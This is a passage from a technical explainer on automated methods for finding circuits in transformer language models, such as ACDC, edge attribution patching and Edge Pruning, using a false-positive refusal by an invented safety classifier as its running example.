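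The KL divergence measures how far the circuit's output is from the model's, so the standard rule works like the matching rule, and the same cancellation can affect it. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers in the example, removing C would raise the divergence to 0.013, and removing B as well would lower it to 0.0003. With τ = 0.02 and the original order, ACDC would again keep only A.

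The divergence has two advantages. It can't be negative on any prompt, so an excessive gap on one question can't offset a missing gap on another. The matching rule gives the same protection only if one takes the distance on each prompt before averaging. The divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, which makes accidental agreement less likely. But it also means ACDC may keep edges that only affect how much probability goes to answers other than "yes" and "no", which is a drawback when studying a false positive.

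### Two rival methods

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older pruning methods, which they adapted to find circuits.

Subnetwork Probing (SP) comes from Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They wanted to know whether BERT, an early Google language model, represents properties such as parts of speech. The usual approach was to train a small network on BERT's internal vectors, but that network might learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a part of BERT that could do the task with all other weights set to zero. Each weight, or group of weights, gets a mask Z between 0 and 1:

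S = σ( (log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β )

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·S − 0.1))

U is a random number between 0 and 1, θ is the parameter that training adjusts, β controls how sharp the mask is, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Because of the stretching and clipping in the second line, Z is exactly 0 when S is below about 0.08 and exactly 1 when S is above about 0.92. So the mask can switch a weight completely on or off, while gradient descent can still adjust θ smoothly. The training objective is the task error plus a penalty of λ times the average probability that a mask is non-zero, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork.

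To turn SP into a circuit finder, Conmy and colleagues replaced the task error with the KL divergence from the full model. They also changed the mask, which originally scaled weights towards zero, so that it blends a component's clean output with its corrupted one. At the end, they rounded each mask to 0 or 1. SP considers all components at once, which avoids ACDC's fixed order. However, it selects nodes rather than edges, so every edge between two selected nodes counts as part of the circuit.

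The other method, Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They found that trained transformers can do without many of their heads. In a translation model, removing a single head from the encoder made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and in half of those cases the translations got better. To remove many heads together, they ranked them by a score that needs one forward and one backward pass. Conmy and colleagues' version for any component C is

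I_C = average over prompts of | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x) |

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and F the metric. The first factor is how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, and the second is how sensitive the metric is to that output. One then keeps the k components with the highest scores, after normalising the scores within each layer.

If the four edges in the example were components in the same layer, their scores before normalisation would be 2.2, 0.8, 0.7 and 0. HISP uses absolute values, so C ranks just behind B, and HISP keeps it if k is at least 3 even though it opposes the error. But HISP scores each component separately, using a gradient at the clean input, so the score can be badly wrong for a component whose effect only appears after others are removed.

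### How well ACDC recovered the known circuits

To compare the methods, Conmy and colleagues treated the circuits from earlier work as the correct answer. At each value of τ (or λ, or k), they measured what share of the known circuit's edges a method recovered and what share of the other edges it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives an ROC curve, and the area under it summarises the method's performance across all settings. An area of 1 is perfect, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

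The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, the Python documentation task (Docstring), and two tiny transformers made with tracr. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, so the true circuit is known exactly. One of the two programs computes the proportion of the letter "x" so far in a list, and the other reverses a list. These are the areas for edges when the methods use corrupted activations:

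| Task | Metric the method optimises | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
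| Tracr, proportion | Distance from correct output | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, reverse | Distance from correct output | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

ACDC is best on all three language tasks with the KL divergence, but only on Docstring with each task's own metric. The paper calls ACDC the optimal algorithm overall, partly because it says ACDC beats both rivals on the list-reversing task, but in its own results ACDC scores 0.200 on that task and HISP scores 0.577. The abstract and conclusion claim only that ACDC can automate part of the work.

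The drop on IOI from 0.869 to 0.589 is the most relevant result for pruning by a gap, because the IOI logit difference has the same form as the false-positive gap and the experiment uses the drop rule. Conmy and colleagues attribute the problem to over-optimisation, in which the circuit performs the task more strongly than the model does. Some small IOI subgraphs reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the model on the paper's sentences.

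ACDC's best-known result is on Greater-Than, where it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and together they covered all five types of component. That circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. This run optimised the probability difference, the metric with an area of only 0.461 over the full range of thresholds, so a good circuit at one threshold is little evidence that neighbouring thresholds give good circuits.

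Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-built circuits used to score each method probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. A method could therefore score lower for leaving out an edge that GPT-2 doesn't use. Their version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges because, wherever the original diagram had an arrow between two classes of heads, they connected every head in one class to every head in the other. Variengien's scrubbing experiments had already cast doubt on that diagram.

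Later work avoids this by training models to have a known circuit. In the preprint *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran ACDC and several other methods on 16 such cases. Even with known circuits, the ranking depended on how they drew the curve. When they compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, ACDC had a lower median area under the curve than a gradient-based method and their own two methods. When they used every available threshold, ACDC had the highest median of all. They caution that ACDC's curve then consists of only 16 settings plus the two end points, whereas most of the others have a point for every distinct score.

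### A correct circuit with the wrong answer

The Docstring results show that recovering the known edges does not guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's output. In this task, a four-layer, attention-only model has to choose the right variable name for the next line of documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak had traced the circuit by hand in 2023.

| Subgraph | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
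|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-built circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

Conmy and colleagues present the 34-edge circuit as a success because it closely matches the hand-built one. It includes five of the heads that Heimersheim and Janiak had identified, and it shows where another head belongs, which they had added later to improve performance. But on average both circuits score a wrong variable name above the right one, while the full model scores the right one higher.

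For a false positive, a similar failure would be a small circuit with plausible heads and a negative gap. It might contain part of the route by which "kill" triggers the alarm, but it would not reproduce the alarm. On the task above, the run that optimised the logit difference did better, since its 98-edge circuit kept the correct sign. The reverse happened on IOI, so neither metric is better on every task. Conmy and colleagues recommend the KL divergence as the least flawed metric they tried, but say that results vary too much between tasks to support general conclusions about the best method.

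### Components that ACDC misses

On IOI, a run using KL divergence and τ = 0.0575 found nine heads. All nine belong to the 26 in the hand-built circuit, and the paper describes them as sufficient for the task. The run missed the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name.

They appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered τ to about 0.004. The circuit at that threshold has 443 edges and includes several heads not reported in the original IOI work, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When ACDC optimised the logit difference, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold, just as the drop rule discarded edge C in the example.

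Conmy and colleagues list this among the main limitations of both ACDC and SP. A low threshold with the KL divergence gives a better chance of finding a correction that was too weak to prevent a false positive, but it leaves many more edges to examine.

ACDC showed a different weakness on the tracr models. Conmy and colleagues used other lists as the corrupted inputs, but a list-reversing program depends on the items' positions, which are the same in every list of the same length. They had to randomise the position information in the corrupted runs, because otherwise ACDC missed every component that depends on position alone. Even then, it did badly on both programs, with the areas of 0.679 and 0.200 in the table. When they replaced removed signals with zeros instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold.

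Zeros are not a better choice in general, however. On IOI with the KL divergence, they reduced ACDC's area from 0.869 to 0.539. On Docstring, a run with zeros kept 177 edges, while a run with corrupted activations at the same threshold kept 98. The run with zeros also had five times the KL divergence. Zeros may suit a compiled program, where an unused component can output nothing, but a trained model rarely works that way. Someone investigating an unexplained false positive also has no known circuit to check the choice against.

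The closest thing to such a case in the paper is a project by Chris Mathwin and colleagues, who used ACDC on a behaviour without a known circuit. GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They compared this prompt with ones that begin "That person" and gave separate nodes to the important token positions. The resulting circuit sends much of the information about gender through the word "is", where the MLP in layer 7 has more incoming edges than any other node. They tested this surprising hypothesis on the unmodified model and confirmed that the late heads in the circuit do attend to "is". Further path patching also supported the route.

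### Testing on a scrambled model

A search through tens of thousands of edges might find a subgraph with the right output by chance. To test for this, Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on reset networks, whose components no longer perform their original functions.

Cao and colleagues had used a similar control for SP. They replaced all of BERT's trained weights except the word embeddings with random ones, then checked whether their method could still find a subnetwork for each task. On a test of sentence structure, the score fell from 86.9 to 54.3. For parts of speech it fell only from 93.4 to 87.5, so most of that result did not require a trained encoder. One can often guess a word's part of speech from the word alone, and the embeddings still identified the word.

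Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer's attention heads and the constant terms in the MLPs. This breaks the computation but leaves general properties, such as the average size of the activations, mostly unchanged. They then used each method to search for a subgraph of the scrambled model whose output matches the original model's. Any success would be spurious, because the scrambled model doesn't have the behaviour.

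They ran this test on a two-layer model with 305 edges, using text in which a pair of tokens occurs twice and the model has to predict the second token when the pair repeats. On the trained model, ACDC did slightly better than the other methods for circuits with more than 20 edges. All the methods came much closer to the original output on the trained model than on the scrambled one. But HISP and SP also made progress on the scrambled model when they replaced activations with zeros, and SP did to some extent with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues conclude that both methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

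The evidence comes from a test on a very small model, where the target was the full output distribution. A false-positive gap is a single number, which is easier to match by accident, particularly when the method can choose among 32,000 edges and has to match the gap on only a few prompts. So the result for ACDC may not hold for the gap rules. A researcher could test this by pruning a scrambled copy of the classifier with the original model's gap as the target. If a few hundred edges of the scrambled copy also produce a gap of +2.0 on the "kill" question, then a circuit of that size in the real model is poor evidence of how the false alarm arises.

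## Faster and finer pruning since late 2023

ACDC's greedy search is slow because it tests one edge at a time. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small with an Nvidia H100 GPU, it took more than five hours for 200 IOI prompts and more than eleven for 400. Meta's code model CodeLlama-13B has about 120 times as many edges as GPT-2 small. Most newer methods instead estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, or attach an adjustable mask to each edge and train all the masks together.

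### Scoring every edge with one backward pass

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP). Suppose an edge runs from component u to component v, and u outputs the vector z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one. Removing the edge changes v's input by z′ − z. If the gap g depended linearly on that input, the removal would change the gap by

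score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · ∂g/∂(input of v)

This is the first-order term of a Taylor series. The derivative is the same for every edge into v. Since v's input is a sum of what earlier components send, a small change to that sum has the same effect whichever edge it comes through. Backpropagation computes this derivative for every component in a single pass, so the whole method is short:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
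2. Do the same on the clean prompt.
3. Run one backward pass from the gap and store the derivative at every component's input.
4. Compute the score of each edge as a dot product, and average it over the prompt pairs.
5. Keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

In the four-edge example used for ACDC, the edges lead directly into the logits and their contributions add, so EAP is exact. The scores are −2.2 for A, −0.8 for B, +0.7 for C and 0 for D. With k = 3, EAP keeps A, B and C regardless of testing order, and C's positive score shows that it works against the error.

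EAP cannot use the KL divergence in this way because the unpruned model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum. The derivative there is also zero, so every edge gets a score of zero. The gap doesn't have this problem, which makes EAP easy to apply to a false positive.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three standard tasks. This surprised them because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs, and the approximation was poor. On the Docstring task, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were roughly twice as large as they should have been.

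### Where the linear estimate fails

Suppose a component in the invented yes-or-no classifier responds to a signal for harmful requests. It adds 2 logits to the gap per unit of signal, up to a maximum of 2. The signal is 3 on the "kill" question and 0 on the "list" question, so removing the edge that carries it lowers the gap by 2. But at a signal of 3 the component already adds its maximum, so the derivative is zero. EAP therefore gives the edge a score of zero, even though the edge accounts for the entire false alarm.

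Estimates can also be too high. Syed and colleagues examined outlying edges on Docstring and found that as they moved each edge from its clean value towards its corrupted one, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating from the slope at the clean end therefore overestimated the total change.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked at the source of these errors for heads and neurons rather than edges. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, then

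true effect = linear estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

One study found that the quadratic term mostly reflects nonlinearities later in the network, not the shape of the component's own activation function. Corrections based only on the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%. The study's method computes the quadratic term for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass.

For GPT-2 on IOI, this correction reduced the average error on the five most important components from 18% to 12%, measured relative to the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 3%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, however, the single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps only reduced it to 18%. On factual recall, the error stayed above 30% in all five models tested, even with five steps.

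Such errors can change which components end up in a circuit. GPT-2's head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would drop it. The correction moves it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the quadratic term to the linear estimate to flag estimates that are likely to be unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

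### Integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues had already proposed a partial remedy in 2024, called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Instead of taking the derivative only on the clean prompt, they blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, run the model on each blend, and average the derivatives:

score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂g/∂(input of v), evaluated at blend k/m

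The sum runs from k = 1 to m, and a blend of 1 is the clean prompt. With m = 5, and assuming that the signal grows in proportion to the blend, the component receives 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Only the first value is below the component's ceiling, where the derivative is 2, so the average derivative is 0.4 and the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. This still underestimates the size of the true effect, which is −2, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. With more steps, the score approaches −2. Blending also makes the KL divergence usable, because the model's output on a blend differs from its output on the clean prompt.

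Hanna and colleagues used five steps and compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. The difference in faithfulness was about 0.1 on Greater-Than for small circuits and at least 0.2 on naming the country of a capital. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits did not work below 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, and removing these heads left nothing of the circuits of 100 and 200 edges. EAP also missed an edge that is essential for this task, from the embeddings to the first MLP.

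On IOI, both methods levelled off at a recovered fraction of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8. A circuit with a recovered fraction of 0.6 would not reproduce the false positive in the Python example. EAP-IG did better on IOI with the KL divergence, so for a false positive it is worth trying both metrics and measuring the gap of each resulting circuit.

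EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the true patching effects than EAP's. But they agreed better with those effects on the top 50 or so edges, which probably matter most for a small circuit.

### From scores to a circuit

After the edges are scored, a circuit still has to be selected from them. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search over the scored edges than from taking the top n. They ranked edges by absolute score, because choosing only the highest positive scores would give a circuit that performs the task better but lacks the edges that oppose the answer. Entrants in the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition also worked on improving this selection step.

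All these scores describe an edge's effect while the rest of the model is intact, so they can miss backup heads. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first, then ACDC on the edges that remain. This gave better results than EAP alone on Docstring. ACDC can then test how edges interact, but it cannot restore an edge that EAP has removed.

Scores can also cancel across token positions. Suppose an edge raises the gap by 0.6 at "kill" and lowers it by 0.6 at the end of the question. Its total score is zero, even though it affects the gap at both positions. Position-aware edge attribution patching, a variant from 2025, scores each position separately and can keep both effects. This gives a more specific explanation of a false alarm, but there are more edges to examine, and positions must be matched up across prompts with different wordings.

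### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues treat the search as an optimisation problem. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives every edge a mask m between 0 and 1, so that

input of v = Σᵤ [ mᵤᵥ · yᵤ + (1 − mᵤᵥ) · ỹᵤ ]

Here yᵤ is u's output in the current run and ỹᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 removes it as ACDC would. Values in between blend the two signals, so gradient descent can adjust all the masks at once. The masks use the same random function as Subnetwork Probing.

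The loss has two parts. One is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. The other encourages sparsity through the L0 norm, which is the number of masks that are not zero. A count has no useful gradient, but because the masks are random during training, one can compute and differentiate the expected count. If s is the share of edges removed and t is a target, the penalty is

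λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Training raises the target t gradually from zero. It also updates λ₁ and λ₂ in the direction that increases the loss, so missing the target brings a larger penalty. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest a final target slightly above 1, which no circuit can reach, so that the loss keeps favoring the removal of edges. High sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone, so they also gave each component a mask that can switch off all its outgoing edges together. At the end, they round masks to 0 or 1 at a threshold such as 0.5.

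They tested the circuits on prompts not used for pruning, unlike earlier work. On a version of IOI with 30 templates, they compared circuits that had lost 96.6% of their edges, which leaves roughly 1,100:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

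The ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a KL divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning takes about the same time with 100,000 prompts because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. Its advantage in faithfulness was smaller on simpler tasks. With a single IOI template, or a choice between "he" and "she", all three methods were similarly faithful until the circuits became very sparse.

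They then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B on Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The circuit kept 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges with an instruction in the prompt and 1,464 with three worked examples, so pruning removed more than 99.96% of the edges in both cases. Accuracy fell only from 82% to 79.25% with the instruction and from 89.25% to 87.25% with the examples. The two circuits shared 653 edges.

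But the circuits changed more answers than these accuracies suggest. The first gave the same answer as the full model on 90% of the prompts and the second on 91.25%. If nearly all the answers were "True" or "False", the changes must have included both new errors and corrections. The first circuit would have corrected roughly a fifth of the model's wrong answers, and so lost part of the behaviour that someone studying those errors wants to reproduce.

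### Changing the loss to match a false-positive gap

Edge Pruning's KL term compares the circuit with the model and does not involve the correct label, so one can use it on false positives as it stands. To concentrate on the gap, one could replace it with a squared difference:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ g_circuit(xᵢ) − g_model(xᵢ) ]² + sparsity penalty

The model's gap on the "kill" question is +2.0. Before the penalty, a circuit that answers "no" with a gap of −2.0 would have a loss of 16, and one with a gap of +3.0 would have a loss of 1 for exaggerating the mistake. Squaring the difference on each prompt prevents errors on different prompts from cancelling.

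This version is untested and has foreseeable problems. The gap stays the same if both logits rise or fall by the same amount, so the circuit could match it even if an unrelated word becomes the most likely output. Adding a small KL term, or matching the two logits separately, would discourage this. Masks fitted only to false positives could also produce a circuit that answers "yes" to everything. One could pair each false positive with a similar harmless question that the model clears, and require the circuit to match the negative gap on that question too.

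Overfitting is probably the larger risk, because there are far more masks than false positives to fit them to. A researcher would need to hold out some false positives from training and measure the gap on those after rounding the masks, since rounding a mask from 0.6 to 1 can change the result.

### Pruning neurons and blocks

Other methods put masks on nodes instead of edges, which makes it practical to prune single neurons. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) uses continuous sparsification, a model compression technique. Each neuron's mask is σ(βs), where σ is the sigmoid function, s is a learned value, and β grows after each pass through the data. The mask varies smoothly with s at first but approaches a step function as β grows, so at the end a neuron stays if its s is positive. Unlike Edge Pruning, this method does not sample masks randomly.

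The loss is the cross-entropy between the full model's output and the circuit's, plus λ times the sum of the masks. Mondorf and colleagues derive the cross-entropy from a KL divergence by dropping a constant. That works if the full model comes first in the divergence, but their formula lists the circuit first.

They trained a small encoder-decoder model on ten ways of editing strings, such as reversing a string or swapping its first and last symbols. For the six operations on single strings, the circuits scored at least 0.94 for similarity to the model's output, where 1 is a perfect match. The method also recovered every neuron in four compiled tracr programs. The harder operations show that a high average similarity can hide changed answers. For appending one string to another, the similarity was 0.90, but the model was right 85% of the time and the circuit only 75%. The circuit therefore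 made a mistake that the model did not on at least a tenth of the inputs.

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) train masks for attention blocks, MLP blocks, heads and neurons in the same run. If a block's mask ends at zero, everything inside the block is pruned too. On Greater-Than, the circuit kept 9 of GPT-2's 144 heads and half of its MLPs, with a KL divergence of 0.048, close to Edge Pruning's 0.044. On IOI, it was less faithful than Edge Pruning, with a KL divergence of 0.466 compared with 0.169.

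Their loss needs a change before anyone uses it on false positives. Besides the KL divergence and a sparsity penalty, it contains the term

max(0, margin − (logit of correct answer − logit of wrong answer))

On the "kill" question, this term would push the circuit towards the correct "no" while the KL term pulled it towards the model's "yes". The term seems to distort the result even on IOI, where the circuit's logit difference is 5.0, compared with 3.6 for Edge Pruning, whose output is much closer to the model's. When the target behavior is an error, it is better to drop the term or replace it with the squared difference in gaps.

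Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their node masks show which nodes are necessary but not which ones exchange information. Suppose a head that responds to "kill" sends its output to ten later components, and only one of these connections causes the false alarm. Edge pruning can isolate that connection, but node pruning keeps all the head's connections to other surviving nodes, so a researcher would still need path patching to find the right one. However, an edge between two whole MLPs doesn't show which of their thousands of neurons matter.

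### A pruning policy that transfers

All of these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that prunes GPT-2 small for many behaviours. For each behaviour, EAP-IG first selects 3,000 candidate edges. The policy can then remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at once, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. After each removal, one run of the model measures how faithful the remaining circuit is. The reward increases as the circuit shrinks and falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target.

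Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, then applied it to seven new behaviours. After brief further training on each, the policy produced circuits of 290 to 700 edges, with faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.995. Faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the empty circuit's. Without the extra training, the circuits were larger (480 to 1,175 edges) but still contained most of the components that earlier researchers had identified, for example 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement.

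Khadka acknowledges that the policy doesn't match a separate search for each behaviour on either circuit size or compute. It might still help someone trace many kinds of false positive in the same model. But it cannot recover an edge that EAP-IG leaves out of the first 3,000, and it was tested only on GPT-2 small.

### Pruning over learned features

A head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes even a small circuit hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore replace parts of the model with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce what those parts compute using features that are mostly inactive on any given input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write directly to several later layers. The features often have a recognisable meaning. For example, one in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B responds to tokens that start with "J", as in "Jacob".

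*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, an April 2026 preprint by Chen, He and Mesgarani, compared ways of pruning such features on IOI and Docstring. An ACDC-style method replaced one feature at a time, but for most features the replacement had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had a non-zero effect. The rest tied at zero, so their ranking was random. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and compensation, the same difficulty that backup heads cause in the IOI circuit.

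Their alternative, feature attribution patching, applies EAP's idea to features. It multiplies the difference in a feature's activation between the two prompts by the vectors the feature writes to later layers, then by the gradient at each of those places, and adds up the results. With only 50 features per prompt, testing features one at a time was slightly better on IOI. In Llama, the KL divergence was 1.26 for one-at-a-time testing and 1.33 for the gradient method. With 200 features, the gradient method was better, at 0.85 compared with 1.22.

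A second version also tests features near the cut-off in pairs. It measures the effect of restoring each one together with a feature already in the circuit, then subtracts the effects of restoring each alone. Without this step, the circuit would have left out the "J" feature, which strengthens a later feature for given names. In Llama, 50 features chosen this way matched the KL divergence of 75 chosen by gradients alone.

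However, none of these circuits comes close to reproducing the model. With 200 features, the recovered fraction on IOI was 0.43 in Llama and 0.55 in Gemma. With the invented Python gaps, the circuit would output "no" at either value. The transcoder also only approximates the original model, so before pruning, one should first check that the model still gives the false positive with the transcoder in place.

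### Costs and choice of method

EAP is the fastest, at 21 seconds for 200 prompts on GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG with five steps should take a few times longer. Haider and colleagues report 350 seconds for node pruning and 2,756 for Edge Pruning. Their times for EAP and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues had published, so they probably copied them, and those times may come from different hardware. They list peak memory as 6 GB for node pruning, 33 GB for Edge Pruning and 73 GB for EAP. The EAP figure is high because they loaded the whole dataset as one batch, which EAP does not require.

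For one false positive, trained masks are a poor choice because they can overfit. On GPT-2 small, ACDC's exact tests are practical with a single prompt. In a larger model, EAP-IG can first narrow the candidates to a few thousand edges, and ACDC can then test those. The resulting circuit explains only that prompt unless it also holds for others.

If an investigator has a few hundred false positives of the same kind, Edge Pruning has the best evidence, provided that some prompts are kept out of training. Node pruning takes less compute and is an alternative for finding the neurons involved rather than the connections between them.

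In models with billions of parameters, the choice of method depends mostly on hardware. Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B took 32 H100 GPUs, while Haider and colleagues pruned the nodes of Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory. EAP-IG takes little enough compute for a first look, but its circuits can fail badly, as Makou and colleagues found in smaller models. Zhang and Wang's single-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. It corrects the scores of individual components, so measuring the gap of the assembled circuit still requires a separate run.

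## Checking a circuit against the full model

A pruning run ends with a circuit and a score, but the score comes from the same prompts and the same ablation that the algorithm used to choose the edges. A circuit for a false positive therefore needs a separate check. Combining the recommendations of several papers gives the following procedure:

1. Freeze the circuit. Fix the list of edges, round any trained masks to 0 or 1, and decide in advance which results would count as a failure.
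2. Collect held-out prompts. These should include false positives that played no part in the pruning or in the choice of threshold, and similar harmless questions that the model clears.
3. State the ablation, including which corrupted prompt goes with each clean one.
4. Run the circuit alone, with corrupted values on every edge outside it. If the circuit is sufficient, the gap on each prompt stays close to the full model's.
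5. Run the model without the circuit, with corrupted values on the circuit's edges and everything else intact. If the circuit is necessary, the false alarm stops.
6. Remove the circuit's edges one at a time and record how much each removal changes the gap.
7. Compare the results with those of random circuits that have the same number of edges.

Steps 4 and 6 are close to the faithfulness and minimality criteria from the IOI work, and step 5 is a simpler check related to completeness.

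The cleared questions in step 2 expose a circuit that answers "yes" to everything. If the circuit fails and the researcher goes back to pruning, they need new prompts for the next attempt because the old ones are no longer held out.

In the invented Python example, step 5 should bring the gap on the "kill" question down from +2.0 to around −3.0, its value on the "list" question. If the gap stays positive, some other part of the model can produce the false positive without the circuit. That part may have been active all along, or it may be a backup that becomes active only when the circuit is removed.

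### Averages and individual prompts

Suppose the full model gives a false positive on four held-out questions, and a researcher has three circuits of equal size. The empty circuit has an average gap of −3.0. The numbers are again invented.

| Question | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a background task? | +2.0 | +6.0 | +1.6 | +4.6 |
| How do I shoot a portrait at night? | +1.0 | −1.5 | +0.7 | +3.2 |
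| How do I execute a shell script? | +3.0 | +4.5 | +2.5 | +5.8 |
| How do I blow up a balloon? | +2.0 | −1.0 | +1.6 | +4.4 |
| Average gap | +2.0 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| Recovered fraction F | – | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Average absolute difference from the model | – | 2.75 | 0.40 | 2.50 |

Circuit A has a perfect F because its errors cancel in the average. It answers "no" to two of the four questions and exaggerates the model's mistake on the other two. Circuit B reproduces all four mistakes and stays within half a logit of the model on each, yet its F is lower. The per-prompt difference that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues preferred, shown in the last row of the table, correctly ranks B above A.

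Circuit C also repeats all four mistakes, but its F of 1.5 is worse than an F of 1 because the circuit exaggerates the model's preference for "yes". The model's average gap of 2.0 makes "yes" about 7 times as probable as "no", while the circuit's average gap of 4.5 makes it about 90 times as probable. Circuit C is as far from the model's average as a circuit with F = 0.5, which would have an average gap of −0.5. Circuit C would misrepresent how close the model was to the correct answer.

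Much larger mismatches occur in practice. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) looked for circuits that handle temporarily ambiguous sentences, and one circuit in the small model Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48. The selection rule kept features with a large effect in either direction, so selecting features by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, does not guarantee that a circuit will preserve the full model's balance of positive and negative effects. Faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1 as the threshold fell and more features entered the circuit.

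The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues scores a circuit's performance separately from how closely it matches the full model. For each discovery method, it plots F against the share of edges that the circuit keeps. The performance score is the area under this curve, so a higher F always raises it. The distance score is the area between the curve and the line F = 1, so an F of 1.5 adds as much distance as an F of 0.5. Suppose one method has F values of 0.5, 1.3 and 1.5 at three circuit sizes, and another has 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The first method has the higher average F, 1.1 compared with 0.8, but the second is closer to the model, with an average distance of 0.20 compared with 0.43.

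On a false positive, a circuit gets a higher performance score if it makes the mistake more strongly than the model does, so the distance score is the right one for a false-positive gap. But F is still a ratio of averages, so differences on individual prompts can cancel out, and circuit A would have a distance of zero. It is therefore safer to measure the distance on each prompt as well.

### Six choices in an ablation experiment

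Even with a frozen circuit and a fixed set of prompts, the result depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output |
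| Replacement value | A value from another prompt, an average, zero or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those outside the circuit |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two used the same combination.

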